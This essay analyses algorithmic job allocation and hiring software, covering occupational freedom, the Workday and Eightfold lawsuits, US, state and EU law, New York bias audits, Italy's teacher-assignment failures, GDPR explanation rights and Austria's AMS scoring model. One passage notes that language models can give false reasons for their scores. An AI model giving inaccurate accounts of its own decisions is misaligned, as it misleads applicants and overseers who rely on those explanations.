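The sociologist Yanjie Bian used a 1988 survey in Tianjin to study how people got jobs under China's job assignment system. In *Bringing Strong Ties Back In* (1997), he found that people used close personal connections to reach officials, who assigned jobs as favours. An incorruptible AI could end such favours, but graduates would still have no right to refuse its decisions.

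Belarus has kept a version of the Soviet system. Graduates whose education the state paid for must generally work in an assigned post, typically for two years, or repay the cost. This resembles the bargain Stanczyk defends, but he also warns against letting burdens on basic liberties depend on family wealth. The repayment option does this, because a graduate with rich parents can pay to avoid a post in a village school, while a classmate who can't afford to repay has to take it.

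### An allocator that is always right

Suppose an allocator can predict without error that Ana would be better and happier as a surveyor than as a nurse, but she still wants to be a nurse. The allocator could do four things with this prediction.

The allocator could simply give her the information. She would learn something useful and could ignore it. Her only reasonable complaint would be that the information was collected without her consent.

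The allocator could *make surveying the easiest job to get* by paying for the course and filling in the forms. This is also unobjectionable if nursing stays as accessible as before. But if the allocator put nursing jobs on page 40 of her search results, it would be steering her by hiding options, without giving her a reason to change her mind.

It could *tie her benefits to accepting the surveying job*. If Ana has no savings and needs benefits to pay her rent, she is legally free to refuse but can't afford to. Governments often defend work requirements by saying that people who can contribute should. This principle can't justify penalizing Ana for refusing one particular job, because she could contribute as a nurse. *From Each* (Stanczyk, 2012) goes further and argues that income support should not normally depend on working at all.

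Finally, it could *order her to be a surveyor*. Whether this is the harshest option depends on the penalty. An order backed by a £10 fine would restrict Ana less than a benefit rule that left her homeless.

The objection to forcing people into jobs therefore applies once refusing would cause more hardship than a person can reasonably be expected to bear. A poor person may reach that point long before the state issues any orders.

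A defender of the allocator could ask what Ana loses by obeying, since she will be happier. One answer is that people enjoy work more, and tolerate more in it, when they have chosen it. This answer works only against an imperfect allocator, because a perfect one would already have counted this effect.

A better answer is that an occupation can be part of who someone is. In *The ethics of choosing careers and jobs*, Cholbi (2020) compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry to argue that people don't have to take whichever job does the most good for others. He says a job should let you do your fair share and also become the kind of person you want to be. The comparison also counts against assigning people to jobs, because few people would let a matchmaker order them to marry someone, even if marriages arranged this way were always happier.

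Many people don't see their work this way, and some choose between two bad jobs because they have no other offers. Choosing may matter less to them, but that is a reason to give them better options, and ordering them to take a particular job would reduce the options they have.

Knowing how someone's life would go also doesn't settle which life they should choose. Ana may accept that surveying would make her happier but still want to be a nurse because nurses looked after her dying father. She cares about something besides her own happiness, which isn't a mistake that a better prediction could correct. Someone has to decide how much it counts, and if the allocator decides, it imposes its values on her.

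Ana's values may also change. At 40, she might want work that leaves more time for her children, or decide to become a surveyor after all. Even if the allocator could predict this, she would need to be free to act on it. The right to leave a job therefore matters about as much as the right to choose it. Ana would lose little freedom through an assignment she could quit next month without penalty, but a great deal through a first choice, even a good one, that bound her for 30 years.

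### Deciding by prediction

Real allocators make mistakes, and some researchers think this is enough to reject most decisions based on predictions about individuals. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then make decisions about them on that basis, such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The paper argues that these systems share flaws that cancel out their promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that are hard to fix with better technology. It concludes that people should treat such a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

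In the abstract of the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues write that the problems cause these systems to "fail on [their] own terms". Their argument therefore applies to systems that don't deliver what they promise. It gives Ana a reason to reject any allocator that exists today, but to reject the perfect one she would need the argument from occupational freedom.

One reply is that people make predictions too. A manager who interviews an applicant is guessing how that person will work, and the managers studied in *Discretion in Hiring* often did worse when they overruled a test. If flawed predictions make a decision illegitimate, much ordinary hiring is illegitimate as well. This argument is a good defence of some screening software, because an employer with 900 applicants has to choose among them somehow. But it does little to justify assigning occupations, since most people can choose for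 themselves and no official needs to predict anything.

Assignment also changes what the system has to predict. A model trained on people who chose surveying could be quite wrong about people who were ordered to do it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include all four critics, discusses the relationship between predicting outcomes and intervening in them.

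## Who is answerable in law

Premise 7 is that someone is accountable for the allocator's mistakes. In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens called the party that has to explain itself the *actor* and the body that judges it the *forum*. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies may have to explain the operation to a medical council that can end her career.

To judge whether a hiring system is accountable, we need to know who answers for it, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. Publishing information isn't enough, since a vendor could put its whole scoring formula online and still owe a rejected applicant no reply. Blame isn't enough either, because people can blame a company that no one has the power to question. Legal liability, such as a duty to pay compensation, supplies the consequence but not always the explanation, as a company may settle a lawsuit for a large sum without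 explaining anything.

### How responsibility slips

Suppose Ana applies for a nursing job at a hospital that uses a vendor's screening software, which is built on another company's language model. The software rates her application "low", and nobody at the hospital reads it. When Ana complains, the hospital's managers say they relied on a product the vendor had tested. The vendor says the hospital wrote the job requirements, switched the feature on and chose whom to reject. The model's developer says it sells a general tool and knew nothing about the job. All of these statements may be true, but none of them explains to Ana why her application was rated "low".

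Nobody can question or fine software. After Air Canada's customer-service chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about refunds, the airline argued in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Tech Policy Press reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. The case was fairly easy because the airline both ran the chatbot and sold the ticket. In hiring, several companies may share those roles.

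A rejected applicant can sue the employer. *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Lawsuits Are About to Explode* (Backaitis, 2025) describes a suit by Arshon Harper, whom Sirius XM Radio rejected for about 150 IT jobs. Harper claims that the company's screening system, made by the vendor iCIMS, used postcodes and schools as stand-ins for race. But someone rejected by 100 different employers would need to file 100 such suits, and each would reveal only a small part of any pattern. Derek Mobley sued a vendor instead.

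### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race.

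One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday says that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

American discrimination laws mainly cover employers, employment agencies and unions, so Mobley first had to show that they could cover a software vendor. Before a hearing in May 2024, the court asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green). An employer unaware of the filter would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, perhaps nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination.

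In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's *agent* if the employer has delegated to it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had done so. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the adverse impact claims continue. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

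At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law. The ruling therefore established that a vendor could be legally answerable for its software, but not that Workday had done anything wrong.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The legal standard for this step is low, and the only immediate effect is that people receive a notice. Judge Lin reasoned that these applicants all share the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, even if employers give its ratings different weight. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination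 is not a basis for denying notice."

Two rulings in 2026 widened Workday's potential liability. On 6 March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees from adverse impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so the ruling could be overturned on appeal.

On 22 June, the judge allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs could therefore hold Workday liable without first proving a case against each of its customers. This closes much of the gap in Ana's example,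 at least in California.

The June ruling also revived a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin had dismissed the claim in March because the complaint did not explain how the software could discriminate against people with physical disabilities. An allocator that used inferred traits would often face such claims, since it is designed to infer things people haven't disclosed.

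### Who has the evidence?

A right to sue is of little use to people who can't get the evidence. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* reports that the tests counted as confidential legal advice because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a published fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not oblige it to reveal the results.

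The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from the customers. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, so the judge encouraged everyone to resolve the problem together. The plaintiffs did win access to demographic reports on Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its hiring.

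The missing evidence now matters a great deal. The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to approve nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and also asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court filings, sets out the company's arguments:

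- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.
- Two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.
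- Applicants report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks because people who join a lawsuit about being rejected will mostly report rejections everywhere, whether or not the software is biased. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers that had the features on with how they fared at those that had them off. That requires applicants' ages, which the plaintiffs don't have.

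The plaintiffs' long runs of rejections don't prove much either, because low odds could produce them as well as bias. Dayton's BIN 1340 cites the plaintiffs' figures that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. If their chance were 3% each time, because they had weak résumés or were aiming high, about one in 21 would get none.

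No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue separately, but few people can afford to take a large company to court over a job they might not have got anyway. In practice, Workday would then have to answer to only a handful of the thousands of people who could sue.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

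A second case does not require proof of discrimination. Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued the hiring platform Eightfold in California in January 2026. They allege that it gathered applicants' personal information from third parties without the applicants' knowledge and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold has denied scraping social media and said it uses data from candidates and customers.

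The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress wrote for companies that sell files on people to lenders, landlords and employers. Rumage (2026), in *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*, says the case could decide whether hiring platforms must follow the same rules as background checks. If Eightfold's rankings count as *consumer reports*, the law works like this:

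1. The employer tells the applicant that it may get a report, and obtains written permission.
2. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer gives them a copy.
3. The applicant can see the company's file on them and dispute anything inaccurate.
4. The company has to investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete what it can't verify.

Under this law, Ana would be entitled to an explanation before the hospital gave the job to someone else, whatever her race or age. According to Newser's *Job Seekers Sue Over AI Company's Screening Tech*, Kistler's lawyers argue that consumer protection laws have no exemption for AI. They want Eightfold and its clients to reveal what data they use and how they rank applicants.

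The plaintiffs must still persuade a court that the law applies. A company that processes only an employer's own records looks less like a credit bureau than one that builds files from outside sources, so the disputed facts about Eightfold's data matter. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that the law could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

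The right to dispute a report also works better for facts than for forecasts. If Ana's file wrongly lists her as having no nursing degree, she can send a copy of the certificate, but she has no comparable document to dispute a score of three out of five for likely success.

### The federal retreat

For decades, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, could investigate and sue employers, so applicants did not have to rely on their own lawsuits. In 2024, it supported Mobley, citing its own guidance on adverse impact from algorithms.

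The EEOC later deleted the guidance. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using adverse impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). That September, the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints that relied only on adverse impact.

A presidential order can't repeal an act of Congress, so the rule from *Griggs* still stands and people can still sue. But the order matters more for software than for most hiring practices. Software rarely leaves evidence of intent to discriminate, so adverse impact is usually the only claim available. Applicants also seldom know that a machine scored them, or how it scored anyone else. An agency with the power to demand records could find a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

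### The states

Some states have moved in the other direction. California regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated decisions. They count a vendor as an employer's agent if it carries out a traditional hiring function. They also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, which could spare future plaintiffs some of the difficulties Mobley faced.

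Illinois and Connecticut focus on the employer. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use it. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers accused of discrimination from defending themselves by pointing to their use of automated technology, the excuse the hospital gave Ana. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) adds that the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but does not have to. Employers therefore have a reason to choose their vendors carefully.

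Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have gone furthest by requiring both developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, and chances to correct data or ask for a human review. Companies will answer mostly for whether they followed those steps, and less for whether their software treated people fairly.

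### The European Union

American discrimination law is mostly enforced after someone complains, while the EU's AI Act assigns duties before a system is used on anyone. The Act classes systems as *high-risk* if employers use them to filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotions and dismissals, or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

The Act divides responsibility along the chain in Ana's example. The *provider*, usually the vendor, has to manage risks, check its training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. It then certifies, usually by its own assessment, that the system complies. The *deployer*, here the hospital, has to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep logs, and tell applicants that it is using the system. A hospital that substantially modifies the system can become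 its provider. The developer of a general-purpose model has to give technical documentation to companies that build on it.

These companies answer to national authorities, which can demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. Applicants can complain to an authority and ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them.

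The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The Act gives rejected applicants no right to compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Applicants can still sue an employer under national discrimination law, where secrecy may be riskier than it was for Workday. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must then rebut.

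| Law | Who must answer | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | Employers, and possibly vendors as their agents | Courts, mainly in private suits | In force, but federal agencies have dropped adverse impact |
| California discrimination law | Employers and their agents | State civil rights agency and courts | In force |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | State human rights agencies and courts | In force |
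| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers | State human rights commission and courts | Ban on the AI defence in force; fuller notices from October 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and employers | State attorney general | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers | National authorities | From 2 December 2027 |

### One allocator for a whole labour market

All these laws assume that many employers choose among applicants. If one allocator assigned every job, some of Mobley's difficulties would disappear. There would be one system to examine, rather than one that thousands of customers had set up differently, and one body would hold all the records. In the United States, the allocator would fit the legal definition of an employment agency much better than Workday did, because its whole purpose would be to find workers for employers.

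It would be harder to say what the allocator had done wrong. An adverse impact test compares groups' pass rates, which would all be 100% if everyone got a job. A court would have to compare the jobs that different groups got, and so decide whether being sent to surveying instead of nursing is a harm. With no employers outside the system, the court would also have nothing to compare the allocations with unless the allocator assigned some people by another method.

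Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A court can order a hospital that wrongly rejected Ana to offer her the next nursing vacancy. If the allocator had misjudged 50,000 people, moving them all into the right jobs would displace other workers, many of whom would have trained for years. Judges might well award compensation instead and leave the assignments in place.

If a private company ran the job-allocation system, the state would depend on it too heavily to credibly threaten to shut it down. If the state ran it, taxpayers would pay any fine. The EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined.

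A state could also take away people's ability to sue, as Congress did in 2004 when it ended the American doctors' lawsuit over the residency match. People assigned by an allocator would need a right to challenge it that the legislature could not remove by an ordinary vote. Germany's constitution gives this kind of protection to the right to choose an occupation, but that right would probably forbid the allocator altogether.

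## Whether audits, explanations, human review and appeals work

A law can make a hospital answerable for rejecting Ana, but this helps her little unless someone finds the mistake in time to correct it. An audit can reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants, and an explanation can show an applicant what counted against her. Human review can stop a bad decision before it takes effect, and an appeal can reverse it afterwards. Governments and courts have tried all four on systems that choose, place or rank workers.

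### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor calculates the pass rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its *impact ratio*, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

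The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. It does not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

A tool can do well on this test and still be useless. If software gave every applicant a random score, large groups would pass at nearly the same rate, so its impact ratios would be close to 1. The scores wouldn't help an employer find good nurses, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether scores predict performance.

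Some real audits come close to this example. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits and found some in which the auditor had tested made-up scores from a random number generator. Those audits could not show anything about how the tool treated applicants.

The median can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

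Missing data also makes these ratios uncertain, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants leave the question blank. If all 20 were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 45/120, or 0.375, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women who passed, the ratio would rise to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case in this way and found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. But the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

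### An audit law with few audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits the way a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice about their tools. Even among the 267 with jobs open in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

This doesn't show that the others broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered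 their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in court. Only nine of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, partly because each audit reports many ratios.

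The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

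Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these audits. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate why so few people complain. One likely reason is that applicants who receive no notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

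The department has since become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner who focused early on algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could produce many more audits, but those audits would still not test whether a tool picks good workers.

### Teachers sent across Italy

In 2016, Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country, as part of a reform called *Buona Scuola* ("good school"). According to AlgorithmWatch, the system cost €444,000 and was meant to combine each teacher's points and preferred destinations with the available vacancies. *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) explains that the system followed fixed if-then rules and had not learned from data. In principle, anyone with the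 code and the data could therefore trace why a teacher got a particular post.

The software sent thousands of teachers to the wrong places. One teacher from Manfredonia, in south-east Italy, got a post about 1,000 kilometres away while colleagues with fewer points got posts nearer home. Lettere Meridiane's *Silurato e affondato l’algoritmo canaglia* (2016) reports that a labour court ruled in the teacher's favour. That September, the education minister told parliament that about 3,000 teachers, or 2.4% of applicants, were going to court.

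The procedure was a variant of deferred acceptance, but because of how it handled ties in teachers' lists, a post that a teacher preferred to her own could go to someone with lower priority. Teachers could not tell this from their own results. When the union Gilda asked to see the algorithm, the ministry refused, and the union had to go to court. Molise Tabloid reported that computer experts from two universities in Rome then examined the source code and found many faults.

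In 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, gave two rulings on the 2016 assignments. The first, in April, required that people be able to know the rule an algorithm applies. The second, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), set out three principles:

- People have a right to know that an algorithm is making decisions about them, and to understand its logic.
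- A human must be able to check the result and confirm or overrule it.
- The algorithm must not discriminate.

The court accepted automation and encouraged it for large, routine procedures with objective criteria. But it rejected trade secrecy as an excuse, reasoning that a company that supplies software for official decisions accepts the need for transparency. It also held that the procedure was unlawful simply because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts.

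This helps claimants a great deal. Without the data, Mobley's lawyers have struggled to prove that Workday's tools are biased, whereas the Italian ministry's failure to explain its software counted against the ministry. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III, November 14, 2022* reports that a court in Naples went further in 2022 and held that an explanation must also make sense to a non-technical person. Handing over thousands of lines of code would therefore not be enough.

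But some of the teachers who sued had to wait until the 2018–19 school year for suitable posts. The ministry dropped the 2016 system, but a later one also put some teachers behind colleagues with lower scores, as AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* describes. The lawsuits exposed mistakes and helped some teachers, but they did not stop the ministry from introducing another faulty system.

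### A right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to private employers as well as ministries. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless they explicitly consent or the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law. If the exception is consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

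In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The ruling leaves companies that only produce scores less room to argue that they decide nothing. By the same reasoning, a vendor makes a decision about Ana if the hospital nearly always rejects the people the vendor's software rates "low". It is less clear whether the vendor makes a decision if a recruiter treats the rating as one consideration among several.

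A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had actually used their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

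A useful explanation of a job score might be: "You scored 42, and the cutoff was 60. We found no nursing licence. With one, you would have scored 71." Ana could see that the software had missed her licence. If it had instead marked her down for two years out of work, she would know what had lowered her score, but not whether such a gap makes anyone a worse nurse.

Scores from language models are also harder to explain accurately, because a model can give false reasons for a score and can score the same résumé differently from one run to the next. To find out how much the licence affected the score, a vendor would have to score the résumé many times with the licence and many times without it.

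### Reviewers who follow the machine

Human review can catch errors only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 528 people choose job candidates of different races, with or without help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of all races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) treats such results as a reason to test models before using them for hiring advice.

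The 90% figure is the highest across the study's conditions, and the participants were not filling real jobs. A recruiter filling a real vacancy has more reason to be careful, but may also have to read 200 applications in an afternoon.

Reviewers do better in some settings. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people tried to identify candidates' occupations from short biographies, and accurate models improved their performance. Some models reduced bias in the final choices while others increased it, so an employer can't assume that a human reviewer will cancel out a model's bias.

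The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in an American county who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made some of their risk scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. They had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them, while a recruiter who sees only a score and the résumé it came from has much less to go on.

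Even a reviewer who catches many errors can do more harm than good. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones but overturns a tenth of the right ones, which fixes 50 mistakes and creates 90. If the software had got 400 wrong, the same reviewer would fix 200 mistakes and create only 60. Review is therefore most useful when the software is poor, but that is also when an employer has the least reason to use the software. *Discretion in Hiring* found that managers who more frequently overruled a fairly good hiring test hired people who left sooner.

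### Austria's three groups

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to score everyone who was out of work. Its model used facts such as age, sex, citizenship, education, care duties and past occupation to predict a person's chance of finding a job. *Algorithmic Welfare* (Allhutter, 2021) describes the three groups the model produced. Group H had a predicted chance above 66% of finding work within six months, group N had a predicted chance below 25% over a longer period, and group M was everyone else.

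In a formula for short-term chances that the developers published in 2018, the prediction was

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

where *s* started at 0.10 and rose or fell with each fact about the person. The table starts with an Austrian man under 30 with basic schooling and no other adjustments.

| Job seeker | Change in *s* | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0 | 52% |
| Woman, otherwise the same | −0.14 | 49% |
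| Man with a health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with a health impairment | −1.51 | 20% |

Care duties lowered *s* by another 0.15, but only for women.

Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, argued that the system was probably illegal under discrimination law. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, replied that the model reflected existing disadvantages in the labour market. A lower score could also help someone, because the AMS planned to give the most support to group M. For example, if a man had a 68% chance, a woman with the same record would have about 65%, which would put her in M instead of H and give her better access to training.

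This defence works only near the upper cutoff. At the lower one, the same kind of penalty could push someone from M into N and make expensive training harder to get. The model was also wrong for deciding who should get training, because it predicted each person's chance of work rather than how much a course would raise it. If a course would raise one person's chance from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 55%, the first person should get it, even though the second has better prospects.

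The AMS planned to introduce the system nationwide at the start of 2021, but Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020. VOL.AT reports that the authority found no adequate legal basis for the system and regarded it as prohibited automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but a higher court overturned the ruling and told it to reconsider the case, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

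On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, finding that advisers, not the model, made the decision. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the advisers were trained, always interviewed the job seeker first and could correct a score, which the system could not then change back. The ruling had little practical effect because the AMS had to delete the data in 2020, and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* calls the project permanently dead.

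A right to overrule the software can satisfy a court even if almost nobody uses it. Nobody knows how often busy advisers would have corrected the scores, because the nationwide launch never happened, but experience in Poland suggests they rarely would have. Polish employment offices sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014, and clerks could change the software's choice but did so in fewer than one case in 100.

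### What an appeal needs

To appeal successfully, Ana needs a reason for the decision, access to the data behind it, a deadline early enough to matter, and someone with the power to change the result. She also needs to know where to file the appeal. Marongiu's *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* explains that an Italian administrative court held in 2023 that a dispute over the software for assigning substitute teachers belonged in the ordinary courts. A teacher who picks the wrong court can lose months before a judge considers the complaint.

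Suppose software overlooks Ana's nursing licence because she put it in a sidebar of her résumé. The remedy she needs depends on how the software uses her score.

Under *recommendation*, a job site stops suggesting nursing posts to her. If her profile shows "no licence found", she has the reason and the data, and she can correct the entry herself. The deadline hardly matters because she can search for nursing jobs in the meantime. The main danger is that she never notices the missing suggestions, so the site should show her the information it uses about her without waiting for a complaint.

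Under *screening*, the hospital rejects Ana and will fill the post in two weeks. The GDPR normally gives organisations a month to answer a request for personal data, and up to three for complex requests, so the answer could arrive after someone else has started work. The hospital would have to send the reason with the rejection and keep an interview place open for a few days. Ana needs to see what the software recorded about her and how it affected her score. She probably doesn't need the source code, which an Austrian court might refuse her on trade-secret grounds, according to *Case 3* (2026).

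The appeal should go to a recruiter who can put her back on the interview list, since a help desk at the vendor can't. If the vendor shares her profile with other employers, it also has to correct the profile for them, or she will have to win the same appeal at every hospital. A recruiter can't prove a forecast wrong but can offer her an interview, which takes fairly little effort.

Under *assignment*, Ana could win her appeal and still be sent to surveying. Suppose the missing licence lowered her predicted nursing score from 9 to 4, her surveying score was 8, and Ben's scores were 7 for nursing and 3 for surveying. Correcting her score raises the total for Ana in nursing and Ben in surveying from 7 to 12. The opposite arrangement totals 15, so an allocator that maximizes the total still chooses it. To become a nurse, Ana would have to challenge the rule of maximizing the total, and the appeals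 body would need the power to change that rule or make an exception.

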